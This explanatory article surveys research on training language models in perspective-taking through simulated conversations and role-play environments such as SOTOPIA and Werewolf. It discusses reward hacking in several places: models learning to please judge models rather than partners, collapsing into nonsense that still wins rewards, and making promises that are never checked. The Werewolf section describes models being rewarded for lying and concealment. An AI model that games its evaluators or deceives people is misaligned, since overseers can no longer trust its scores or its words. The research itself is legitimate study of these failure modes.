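# Training language models to take others' perspectives through simulated multi-turn conversation

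## What perspective-taking means for a language model and what a simulated conversation supplies

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Some researchers train such models to understand other people through simulated conversations, in which the model talks for several turns with another agent, often a copy of itself, and then learns from the transcript or the outcome. This matters in practice because an assistant that reasons badly about other minds may miss a user's distress, take a sarcastic remark at face value or help someone who means harm, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *SimpleToM*.

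In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge to others and to predict what they will do. Perspective-taking is the narrower ability to work out how a situation looks to another agent, given what that agent knows and wants. According to simulation theory, one account in cognitive science, people first take another person's perspective and only then answer questions about that person's mind.

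The usual test of perspective-taking is a false-belief question, which a model can answer correctly only by tracking what a character wrongly believes. For example, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. Where does Sally think the ball is? The correct answer is the basket. A model that answers "the box" has reported where the ball is instead of where Sally thinks it is.

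Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, got much better answers to questions about characters' beliefs without any training. Their method, SimToM, uses two prompts. The model first lists only the events that the character knows about, then answers the question from that shortened story. On a collection of Sally-and-Anne stories, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 67% to 81% on false-belief questions. It got 59% when both steps were combined in a single prompt and 96% when people did the filtering by hand, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out who knows what.

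It is unclear how well SimToM generalizes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested it on three newer models and four benchmarks, and it was the best plain prompting method in one of the twelve model-benchmark pairings. SimToM also needs a complete story from an all-knowing narrator, from which the model can delete lines, and a real conversation doesn't provide one. When Wilf and colleagues tried the method on 30 questions about real-world texts, the model sometimes inferred the missing perspective sensibly and sometimes made one up.

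### Inferring, acting and caring

People use "understanding others" to mean three different things: inferring what another agent believes or wants, acting on that inference, and caring about the agent's interests. A model can do one and fail at the next.

Gu and colleagues used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test separately whether models can infer what a character knows and whether they can use that inference. In one story, a sealed can of crisps has gone mouldy, and a shopper called Mary carries it to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5, one of the newest models they tested, scored 98.5% on what characters know, 64.4% on what they will do and 40.0% on whether their conduct was reasonable. The last score is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error.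 Presumably, the model judges Mary as if she knew about the mould. GPT-5 has since had successors, which these scores do not cover.

Models have some of the ability they appear to lack, but don't use it without prompting. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o improved too, but its judgment score reached only 42%. Saxena and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. It recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time, or 63.2% with a reminder. (Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1% and 38.5%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test.) Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the remaining errors come from a lack of ability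 or from a failure to use it. The answer determines whether training has to teach a new ability or only get the model to routinely use one it already has.

Researchers use the term "theory of mind" in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses "literal" theory of mind for predicting others and "functional" for adapting one's own behaviour to the prediction. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on counselling and persuasion dialogues, uses "literal" for inferring mental states from a dialogue and "functional" for forecasting from those states what people will do, which is still literal in the survey's sense. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, use a stricter definition that requires a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, not just good answers. They found that GPT-4o came close to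 human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. This is a fair objection to saying loosely that models "have" a theory of mind. However, nearly all the training experiments measure answers and conduct, so the looser definition is the workable one for them.

Caring about someone is also separate from understanding them and acting on that understanding. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) describes a seller who wants at least $3,400 for a used BMW and meets a buyer with a high opening offer. The seller might exploit the buyer's eagerness by asking for more. That seller would have understood the buyer correctly and acted on that understanding, and the buyer would be worse off. The definition of theory of mind doesn't rule this out.

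### What a transcript leaves out

The running example is another scene from Zhou and colleagues. Two friends are camping in the wilderness with one blanket, and the temperature drops at night. The first camper has the private goal of keeping the blanket, and the second wants to persuade the first to share it. In a sample exchange, the second camper asks for the blanket, hears that the first is cold too, and proposes sharing. The first declines because lying that close would be uncomfortable. The second gives up, puts on more clothes and moves away.

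If this were an ordinary transcript, a reader could not tell whether the discomfort was real or an excuse, or whether the friend who moved away believed it. Most dialogue on the internet is like this. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem a supervision gap. Conversations between people who know each other well would make good examples of informed help, but they are private, and documenting the shared background takes consent and a lot of annotation. Public dialogue is plentiful, but nobody can observe what the speakers believed or wanted. Having another model guess does not solve the problem, because its mistakes go into the training examples.

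In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) note that language models learn from text written by people with intentions and beliefs. A model that learns to predict the next word in that text may also learn, to some extent, to model people. The three researchers interpret earlier tests as showing that this ability is inconsistent, since models do well on some social reasoning tasks but fail when someone changes a trivial detail.

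A simulation can supply three things that a transcript lacks or fixes in advance: a hidden state, a partner's reactions, and an outcome. Whoever sets up the scene decides what each camper wants. The partner reacts to whatever the model says, including things no one ever said in a recorded conversation, and the scene runs until somebody has the blanket. The hidden state is invented, though, and Wang and colleagues say that their simulated states are control variables and do not measure any real user's mind.

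### SOTOPIA and its seven criteria

Much of this training takes place in SOTOPIA, a role-play environment in which two agents with private goals converse and a judge model (a language model that scores conversations or replies) rates them. Zhou and colleagues built it as a test, with 90 scenarios and 40 characters that they combined into 450 tasks. Both agents see the scenario. Neither sees the other's goal, and how much of the other's profile they see depends on the relationship: strangers see nothing, while friends such as the campers see everything except secrets. The agents take turns. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave, and the episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. The judge then scores each agent on seven criteria:

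- Goal completion, 0 to 10: how far the agent reached its private goal.
- Believability, 0 to 10: whether it behaved naturally and in character.
- Knowledge, 0 to 10: whether it learned something new and important.
- Secret, −10 to 0: whether it kept hidden what it wanted to hide.
- Relationship, −5 to 5: whether the exchange helped or harmed the tie between the two, and the agent's reputation.
- Social rules, −10 to 0: whether it broke norms or laws.
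- Financial and material benefits, −5 to 5: what it gained or lost.

The overall score is the plain average of the seven criteria, according to *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up that used the ratings as a training signal. The criteria have different ranges, and their maximums add up to 40, so a perfect agent averages about 5.7. A gain of a few tenths is therefore larger than it would seem on a ten-point scale.

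The criteria mostly measure the agent's own success. The camper who keeps the blanket scores well on goal completion however cold the friend gets, and the friend's interests affect that camper's score mainly through the relationship criterion. To count both campers' interests, researchers have to add or average the two agents' scores.

Zhou and colleagues compared the original judge, GPT-4, with human raters on 200 episodes. When models played the characters, its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.71 for goal completion, 0.56 for relationship and only 0.22 for secrets (1 would be a perfect correlation). When it disagreed with the human raters, it tended to give higher scores. Later experiments often use newer judges, and these correlations may not hold for them.

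An agent's score also depends on its partner. GPT-4 did worse when paired with weak models. In one scenario, its partner kept failing to answer a simple question, and both missed their goals. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 averaged 4.85 on goal completion when paired with people, while people paired with each other averaged 6.15. GPT-4's bargaining shows one reason for the gap. With a target price of $454, a human buyer opened at $400, while GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454 and so couldn't raise its offer without exceeding the target.

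### One round of training

The designs differ in detail, but most follow the same loop. With the two campers it runs like this:

1. A person or a language model writes the scenario and gives each camper a private goal.
2. The model in training plays one camper. A simulated partner, meaning a language model that plays the other speaker, takes the second part. In self-play, copies of one model play all the roles. Before each turn the speaker receives the scenario, its own profile and goal, and the conversation so far.
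3. When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores each camper.
4. The training program either keeps the high-scoring conversations and discards the rest, or turns every score into a reward.
5. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to talk as it did in the better conversations. The updated model then goes back to the campsite, or to a new scene.

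Supervised fine-tuning pairs naturally with selection because it trains a model further to reproduce chosen example texts. If x is everything the camper could see before speaking and y is the reply in a conversation worth copying, the program adjusts the weights to shrink −log p(y | x), which is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. For example, if the sharer proposes taking turns with the blanket through the night, the keeper accepts, and the judge gives both a high score, each turn of that conversation becomes an example. The method is stable and simple, but it depends entirely on the choice of examples. The model learns nothing from the conversations that went badly, because the program discards them.

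Reinforcement learning also uses the bad conversations. The model produces its own replies, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat replies that scored better than expected. The advantage, A, is the score minus the expected score. Two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, are both designed to increase the average of min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), as given in *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Here r is the probability of a token under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes the incentive to move r more than a small margin ε from 1 in one update. PPO estimates A with a second, learned model that predicts the score. GRPO runs the same prompt several times and compares the results. If four runs of the blanket scene scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average would be 5 and the advantages, after division by the standard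 deviation, would be about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

In GRPO, every token of the best run then gets the same 1.3, including the tokens in clumsy remarks. Working out how much each turn contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as conversations get longer. Both kinds of training can also lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as when a camper learns to please the judge without learning anything about the friend.

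Most of the experiments with such loops use open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight), far smaller than the leading commercial systems. They differ chiefly in what they feed back to the model:

| Training signal | In the blanket scene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | One score after the last turn, for instance for keeping the blanket | Does not show which turn mattered |
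| Score per turn | The judge rates the offer to share on its own | A remark can look good and lead nowhere |
| Known mental state | A record that the keeper is cold and dislikes lying close | The generator made it up |
| Likelihood of a real human reply | The probability the model gives to what an actual person said next | Needs human transcripts, and other replies would have been just as good |

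Researchers disagree about which of these a model needs. Jiang and colleagues, whose OMAR system has a single model play every role, think practice is enough and expect social skill to develop from conversation and a reward at the end. Others think the partner's mental state must be used in creating the training data. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the ToMAgent method to train a model to write out that state before it speaks. In Mind2Dialogue, the assistant that writes the example replies sees the state, while the model in training sees only the conversation and the replies. A third group, including Gandhi and colleagues, would ground the training in what real people said, because a judge model's approval is a poor guide to how people talk. A fourth view, concerned more with motive than skill, is that simulated conversation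 can shape a model's values so that it gives weight to the other party's interests as well as reading them correctly.

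## The view that practice in self-play conversation is enough

People learn most of their social skills by talking to each other and living with the results, not by being told what others believe. Jiang and colleagues think language models should learn the same way. They object that imitation has the model copy fixed demonstrations, and that the usual reinforcement learning for language models rewards single answers to questions with a known solution. Neither method lets a model say something, get a reply and deal with the consequences. Their precedent is AlphaGo, which learned Go and discovered new strategies by playing against itself.

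Suppose the second camper earns a reward for getting a share of the blanket. The camper will do better after working out why the friend refuses. If the friend is cold, an offer to take turns might work. If the friend dislikes lying close, the campers could spread the blanket over two sleeping bags. Rewarding the outcome therefore indirectly rewards understanding the friend's perspective correctly, and nobody has to label a belief or teach the model a theory of minds.

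The argument holds only if working out the friend's perspective is the easiest way for the camper to get a high score. In most of these conversations another language model decides the score, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won. If the judge model also gives high scores to vague friendliness, the camper can learn that instead of learning to understand the friend.

### Imitating the conversations that went well

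A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a simple version, *SOTOPIA-π*, in 2024. It combines two ways people learn socially, copying others and repeating what worked. For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios from short prompts about social life. For instance, "Travel without food" became a road trip on which one friend wants to keep driving and the other wants to find a town. None of the training scenarios appeared in the test.

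In the imitation step, two copies of GPT-4 acted out each scenario with ten pairs of characters. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, then learned to reproduce the conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. In the second step, called self-reinforcement, Mistral-7B talked to itself and learned from the top fifth of those conversations.

On all 90 test scenarios, with GPT-3.5 as the partner, untrained Mistral averaged 5.07 on goal completion. Self-reinforcement alone raised the score to 5.83, imitation alone to 7.27, and imitation followed by self-reinforcement to 7.62, which matched GPT-4. Self-reinforcement, the step closest to pure practice, therefore raised the score much less than copying a stronger model did. This may understate the value of practice, because the small model got only one pass at it and had little skill to start from. The order of training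 also seems to matter, since on a sample of hard scenarios, starting with imitation gave a score of 5.71 and starting with self-reinforcement gave only 3.92.

All of these scores came from GPT-4, which had also chosen the training examples. The team therefore asked people to rate 28 conversations per model from the hard scenarios:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
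| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 as the player | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The full training improved the model by 2.46 points by the judge's ratings and 1.40 by the human raters'. The gap between the judge's ratings and the humans' grew as training went on, and it was larger than the gap for GPT-4 itself, so general leniency can't explain all of it. Presumably the small model learned partly to handle social situations and partly to write what GPT-4 rates highly. The human result is also uncertain because the sample was small. The gain in goal completion just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), although the gain in the overall score was clear.

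The full training did little harm to Mistral's general knowledge. Its score on the MMLU test went from 49.2% to 48.6%, whereas self-reinforcement alone lowered it by almost six points. The team also tested a scene in which one character wants to injure somebody and the other wants to prevent it. In the attacker's role, untrained Mistral and the imitation-only model always said they would go ahead. The fully trained model did so 44% of the time, as did GPT-4. This surprised the team, since they had trained the model only to reach goals, but the result comes from nine conversations per model in a single scenario.

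### Working out which remark deserved the credit

When SOTOPIA-π keeps a conversation, the model learns to copy all of its character's turns, good and bad. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too coarse because the quality of a single remark is only weakly related to how the conversation ends. A correct answer in mathematics usually needs correct steps, but in a negotiation a clumsy remark may do no harm, a misleading one may help, and small talk that doesn't advance the goal may keep the other person negotiating.

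Yu and colleagues' solution is to have GPT-4o read the whole conversation after it ends and rate how much each remark contributed, from 0 to 1. The remark's reward is that rating times the final score. Suppose the blanket scene ends with a score of 8 after the sharer has asked politely, then insulted the friend, then proposed taking turns. Ratings of 0.5, 0 and 1 would give the three remarks rewards of 4, 0 and 8. They calculate rewards this way for three of the seven criteria (goal completion, relationship and knowledge), rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and take the average.

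During training, however, the model proposes several new replies at some point in a conversation, and nobody knows how the conversation would have ended after each one. A second model therefore learns to predict the rewards from the conversation up to that point. The first model, Qwen2.5-7B, begins by imitating conversations between copies of GPT-4o and then practises single replies, with these predictions as its rewards.

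Yu and colleagues compared several ways of sharing out the credit, all on the hard scenarios and with the imitation-trained model as the partner:

| Reward for each remark | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The full final score for every remark | 5.61 |
| The full final score for one chosen remark | 6.64 |
| A share of the final score, with all shares adding up to it | 6.74 |
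| The final score times a separate rating for each remark | 7.21 |
| As above, averaged over goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Giving every remark the conversation's final score made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. However, the model practised one reply at a time during this training and never played a conversation through to its end. The experiment therefore shows that a uniform outcome score is a poor label for single replies, but it doesn't show that an outcome reward would fail if the model practised whole conversations.

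Another comparison supports those who emphasise outcomes. When GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing how the conversation ended, training did not improve on imitation alone (6.69 against 6.76). When GPT-4o could see the ending, the same procedure reached 7.81. Knowing the outcome helped a great deal, as long as the remarks that produced it were identified.

With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, slightly above GPT-4o's own 6.97. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model did more than copy its teacher. They also claim that the gains don't come from reward hacking, because the gains appear with five partners, five judge models and human raters. Goal completion was higher than for the imitation-trained model with every partner, but the gain ranged from 1.48 points with GPT-4o to 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

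The human ratings support a weaker claim. The judge scored the model 0.97 points higher than one trained by the SOTOPIA-π method (7.81 versus 6.84), while people scored it 0.48 points higher (5.89 versus 5.41). Adding the relationship and knowledge criteria to a goal-only reward raised the judge's score by 0.60 points and the human raters' score by 0.09. So people agreed that the model had improved, but hardly noticed the improvement from the extra criteria.

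The model also got worse at keeping secrets, which the reward did not measure. Its score for this over all 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61, and it fell below −1 with two other weightings of the same three criteria. The overall average still rose from 3.55 to 3.94. Perhaps the model learned, correctly, that confiding in people improves relationships and yields information, but confiding can harm a character with something to hide.

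### One model in every role

In OMAR (February 2026), Jiang and colleagues return to whole conversations and give each participant a single reward at the end. Whoever sets up a scene has to specify the roles, the goals, when the conversation stops, and how to score the ending.

At turn t, the model writes a remark for each participant i from the shared conversation so far, cᵗ, and that participant's private role, pᵢ:

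yᵢᵗ = f(cᵗ, pᵢ)

All participants speak simultaneously in each turn. The program then adds their remarks to the shared conversation, which everyone sees before the next turn. In the blanket scene, the sharer asks for the blanket while the keeper remarks on the cold, and neither can respond to the other until the second turn. Real conversations don't work like this, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, but this method lets the program generate all of a turn's remarks in one batch. The same program works for groups of different sizes, though the batch size limits how many can take part.

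OMAR's layout comes from GRPO, but it replaces repeated runs of one prompt with the participants in one conversation. These participants affect each other and have different goals, which rules out GRPO's way of calculating advantages. If the campers agreed to take turns and both scored 8, each score would equal the group average, so their good solution would earn an advantage of zero. OMAR therefore uses PPO, which includes a model called the critic that predicts scores.

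Ordinary PPO treats a conversation as one very long string of tokens and passes the final reward back through all of them. The longer the conversation, the noisier the credit for any one token becomes. OMAR splits the calculation into two stages:

1. The program treats each turn as a single step. It assigns the final reward to the last turn and works backwards, so that earlier turns receive credit that shrinks with distance from the end. The critic's estimate at the last token of a turn stands for the value of the whole turn.
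2. The program places each turn's credit at the end of that turn, as if it were a reward, and works backwards again through the tokens of that turn only.

In simplified form, the credit for a turn is

Aₜ = Rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ + 0.9 · Aₜ₊₁

where R is the reward at that turn, V is the critic's estimate and 0.9 is the decay that Jiang and colleagues used. Take three turns, a final reward of 8 and, to keep things simple, estimates of zero throughout. The last turn gets 8, the middle turn gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the first gets 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48.

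If the sharer's middle remark was the insult, it still gets 7.2. The training program reinforces it almost as much as the offer that rescued the evening, and more than the polite opening. A critic with real estimates would make all three numbers smaller, and a very good one might take credit away from the insult, but the critic is trained on the same final scores. Splitting the calculation into stages makes the credit less noisy but doesn't identify which remark was good. The method of Yu and colleagues would have given the insult no credit.

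### What the model learned in SOTOPIA

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations. From each one, they kept the characters, the background and at most the first two rounds of dialogue, then let the model play out the rest with up to five turns per participant. GPT-5 scored each participant on the seven criteria, and the combined score became the reward. Before this training, they used supervised fine-tuning to give the model a reasonable start.

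Progress is hard to measure when the trained model plays both sides. If a seller gets better at pushing the price up and the buyer gets better at pushing it down, their scores may not change. The researchers therefore set up an "arena" in which the trained model held 100 conversations with the original Qwen. For comparison, the model from Yu and colleagues also talked to the original Qwen.

OMAR did better than both on the criteria used for the reward, by moderate margins. (Jiang and colleagues left out secrets and financial benefits, on which every model scored close to zero.) The margins were larger on five criteria not used in training: seeking compromise, persuasion, using promises to get cooperation, expressing empathy and looking for mutual benefit. Compromise seeking improved the most.

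The researchers think this happened because, when two goals conflict, an agent that insists on everything often gets nothing, while one that finds a middle position gets partial credit from the judge. In one of their examples, a seller wants $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wants to pay $1.50. The trained model offers $1.80 with delivery if the buyer orders in bulk. That is a sensible bargain, and proposing it takes some idea of what a retailer needs. This example is about the best evidence in the paper for the view that practice is enough.

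But GPT-5 scored the training conversations and GPT-5-Chat scored the test, including the five new criteria. A model that has learned what earns high scores from one GPT-5 model has presumably learned much of what earns them from the other. The competing model from Yu and colleagues was trained on ratings from GPT-4o, so the comparison probably put it at a disadvantage. With SOTOPIA-π, human ratings showed a little over half of the improvement that the training judge's scores showed. OMAR's SOTOPIA results include no human ratings, so they can't show whether there was a similar gap. Advocates of human data also raise the problem of how a judge's scores compare with the replies of real people.

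The new criteria are also less independent of the old ones than they may appear. An agent that acknowledges feelings and proposes compromises would do well on relationship and goal completion too. Some of the behaviour also consists of promises the model never has to keep. In another example, one character wants fried chicken and the other is trying to eat healthily, and the model proposes chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. The simulation ends before the next day, so nobody checks whether the model would follow through, and a judge that gives credit for promises will reward the model either way.

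It's also hard to say how much of the gain came from practice. Jiang and colleagues compared their trained model with the original Qwen, which had been through neither the supervised fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning, and they don't report a score for the model between the two stages.

### Werewolf

A party game avoids the problem of the judge, because its rules determine the winner. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The villagers don't know anyone else's role, though some have special powers, such as the Seer, who can provide information about other players' identities. After each round of discussion, the players vote to eliminate someone. The villagers try to identify the werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers.

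Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, on about 3,200 game samples. The model played every role. Each player on the winning side received 1 and each player on the losing side 0, with a cut of a quarter for players whom the others had eliminated early. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Scoring wins needs no judge model, so this result is cleaner than any of the SOTOPIA scores. The paper gives a win rate only for the werewolf side, so it is unclear whether the model got equally good at catching liars.

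To explain the wins, the researchers counted how often players showed certain behaviour:

| Behaviour | Players who survived | Players who were out |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf steers the vote towards a villager | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports its teammates | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects a player with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

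Jiang and colleagues present this as social intelligence that emerged in training. However, the table compares survivors with eliminated players, not the trained model with the untrained one. Even if training had changed nothing, werewolves who hide well would outlast those who don't. The table does show that such behaviour correlates with survival, so a reward for winning would tend to reinforce it. Showing that training produced the behaviour would require the same counts for the model before training.

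Still, hiding an identity is closer to perspective-taking than most of what SOTOPIA measures. One werewolf in the published examples claims to be the last remaining Seer, at a point when the villagers need someone to tell them whom to vote out. That lie depends on what the villagers know and what they want to hear, although a model could also have picked it up as a stock move from transcripts of the game. (What it means to reward a model for concealment is a question about objectives, separate from whether the model has learned the skill.)

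### Reward hacking and the three remedies

The training went wrong easily. The reward came only at the end, so a poor turn in a conversation that ended well was rewarded like a good one, as with the insult that earned 7.2. Werewolf made this worse, because one side wins every game however badly both play. If all the players talk nonsense, the winners' nonsense still earns a reward of 1, and the model becomes more likely to produce it. Jiang and colleagues often saw their models repeat the game's instructions, mix several languages or lose the required format.

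They used three remedies:

- **A better start.** Supervised fine-tuning on good conversations, including Werewolf games between human experts, showed the model what sensible play looks like before it began to practise.
- **A filter on each turn.** GPT-5 checked whether every remark was natural for a player, showed at least some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the common kinds of nonsense. A remark that failed received no credit, whatever the outcome. In the blanket example, a middle turn that failed the check would get 0 in place of 7.2.
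- **Stopping early.** The researchers ended training when reward hacking became severe, when a large share of turns failed the filter, or when the model's output kept getting more random.

They report that training fails easily without these measures and produces little of interest. Even with the measures, they list reward hacking as a significant challenge, particularly in long conversations and zero-sum games.

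According to the paper's abstract, social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision". This is true in the sense that nobody labelled beliefs or wrote ideal replies about the other person's state of mind. But people played the expert games that the model first imitated, wrote SOTOPIA's criteria and decided what the filter should reject. GPT-5 then judged every turn. The method is best described as an outcome reward with a minimum standard for each remark. It's unclear how well it would work with the outcome reward alone, but training reportedly fails without help, which suggests the reward alone wouldn't achieve much, at least for a model of this size.

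The filter would catch a camper who recites the instructions or answers in the wrong language, but a fluent, well-reasoned insult might pass all four checks and keep its score of 7.2.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that small models are part of the problem, because they lose track of long conversations and copy what others have said. They call for tests with larger models. That seems right. A stronger model would need less help to stay coherent, but it might also find subtler ways to please a judge, which would be harder to filter out than a sentence in the wrong language.

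### Two models, or a goal for each turn

OMAR's copies share their weights, so the model always practises with a partner that reasons as it does. In *Joint Training Optimization*, Wu and Hicke train two models side by side. The pair earns its reward when the conversation as a whole hits a chosen target, and neither model is rewarded for winning. In their test, a model playing a doctor and a model playing a patient learned to adjust how much the patient discloses. Several rounds of training beat the baseline, but Wu and Hicke describe the results as preliminary and the trends as noisy. They eventually want simulated learners of known ability and a standardised tutor to assess real learners. For these uses, a predictable partner is more useful than one that is hard to beat.

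In August 2026, Wang, Chong and colleagues went back to rewarding single remarks in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, a different paper from Mind2Dialogue, whose first author is also named Wang. They worry that models find phrases that raise the score without learning any social reasoning. They also think it is a mistake to judge every remark by the final goal, since a greeting and a closing offer serve different purposes.

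For each turn, their model first assesses the situation and sets out a strategy with an objective for that turn, then writes a reply based on the strategy. To score the reply, a judge rates progress towards the goal before and after it. The program divides any improvement by the points left to gain, so a rise from 4 to 7 counts as 3/6 = 0.5. It divides any loss by the score already reached, so a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −2/4 = −0.5. It then converts these results to a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25. In the blanket scene, the insult would now lose credit as soon as it set the sharer back, whatever happened later.

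Many remarks change the goal score so little that noise in the judge's scoring outweighs the change. When Wang and colleagues made eight copies of a dialogue that differed only by something like an extra space or one changed word, the variance of the judge's scores ranged from 0 to 0.6. Their program therefore generates several replies and calculates the variance of their goal scores. If the variance is above a threshold, the program rewards progress towards the goal. Otherwise, it rewards the reply for following the strategy. A further term penalises the model for repeating its own previous turn. The best threshold was 0.3, which trivial edits can exceed, so some turns presumably pass it because of noise alone.

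They also tried letting the model label each turn as being about the goal or the relationship, and rewarding the turn according to that label. After about 50 training steps, the model labeled every turn as being about the relationship, and it ended up slightly worse on the hard scenarios than before reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the two rewards were on mismatched scales.

With the variance rule and GPT-4o as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.78 on goal completion over all scenarios, compared with 8.19 for GPT-4o itself, a gain of 7.2% (7.32% in the abstract). On the hard scenarios it scored 7.65, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o and 7.17 for the model from Yu and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training rewards and GPT-4o did the final scoring, so the test is more independent of the training than OMAR's was. In a small human check, three linguistics students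 jointly picked the best strategies and replies for 50 dialogue contexts. They preferred the full method, but only over versions that trained the two stages one after the other.

The same experiments help to separate practice from imitation. Within the two-stage format, untrained Qwen scored 6.74 over all scenarios. Imitating GPT-4o raised the score to 8.27, and reinforcement learning added another half point, so about three quarters of the gain came from copying a stronger model. But Wang and colleagues also report that plain Qwen improved from 6.71 to 8.13 when trained by GRPO with goal completion as the only reward. This supports outcome rewards more than the result from Yu and colleagues, in which a uniform final score made the model worse. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say which result is typical.

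These scores all measure how a model behaves in conversation, and a high score doesn't show that the model worked out what its partner was thinking. The two-stage method at least makes the model write down its guess. In one example, the model writes that its friend Sophia probably feels hurt and neglected because of a new friendship, and it uses this guess to plan a reassuring reply. None of the rewards depends on whether the guess is right, even though the scenario includes Sophia's private goal, which could be used to check it.

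## The view that the partner's mental state must be written into the training data

A model can learn very little about the other person from a score at the end of a conversation. If the sharer ends up with half the blanket, a reward of 8 doesn't show whether the friend gave in to a good argument, felt guilty or got tired of talking. The model would need a great many such scores to learn why friends refuse things. Hwang and colleagues also worry about reward hacking, because a model that learns only from remarks that led to success never has to reason about its partner.

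Yet whoever runs the simulation already has the missing information. In SOTOPIA's notes for the blanket scene, the keeper tolerates cold badly and feels a greater need for the blanket than the friend does. Proponents of this view think it is wasteful to write such a state, hide it, and then teach the model from outcomes alone. They think the state should guide the text that the model learns from.

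The methods differ in which participant has access to the partner's mental state. ToMAgent requires the model being trained to guess it. In the ToMATO dataset, the characters record their own mental states. In Mind2Dialogue, only the assistant that writes the example replies has access to the partner's state.

### Guessing first, then speaking

Hwang and colleagues illustrate ToMAgent with the blanket scene and cast the model in training as the keeper. The procedure runs as follows:

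1. The program takes the opening of a conversation, at most four turns long, so that neither camper has reached a goal yet. The openings come from the SOTOPIA-π training scenarios.
2. The model writes two alternative accounts of what is going on in the campers' minds. Each has to cover at least three of five things: beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. One account might be that the friend is shivering and will settle for any warmth, and the other that the friend wants equal treatment and will resent a refusal.
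3. For each account, the model writes two possible remarks, which makes four candidates.
4. The program continues the conversation from each candidate for up to four more turns, with the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the friend.
5. A Gemini model scores from 0 to 10 how far each camper has reached their own goal, and the program takes the mean of the two scores.
6. The program keeps every candidate with a mean of 9 or more. If none gets that far, it keeps the best one.
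7. The model learns to reproduce the accounts and remarks that survived.

Suppose a flat refusal scores 10 for the keeper and 1 for the friend. The mean is 5.5, so the program discards the refusal. An offer to swap the blanket every two hours might score 9 for both campers, so the program keeps it. If only the keeper's score counted, the refusal would score higher than the offer.

Each surviving candidate becomes two training examples. Let H be the scenario, the speaker's goal and the conversation so far, m the account of the campers' minds, and u the remark. Training then minimises

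−log P(m | H) − log P(u | H, m)

The first term trains the model to write a useful account, and the second trains it to speak in accordance with that account. The look-ahead happens only while the program collects examples. Once trained, the model writes an account before each remark, which adds about 4.5 seconds per turn. Scoring the training conversations cost less than five dollars, and each training session took about four hours on a single graphics card.

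The program keeps a guess about the friend's mental state if the conversation goes well, and never compares it with the friend's real goal. If the keeper wrongly decides that the friend is angry, and then makes a conciliatory offer that pleases everybody, the wrong guess enters the training data. The program discards a correct guess if a clumsy remark then spoils the conversation. Hwang and colleagues accept this. They regard mental states as subjective and define a useful one as one that helps the agent reason about its partner and reach its goals. ToMAgent is therefore closer to outcome-based training than its name suggests, although it adds a written guess before each remark.

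### How much prompting alone achieves

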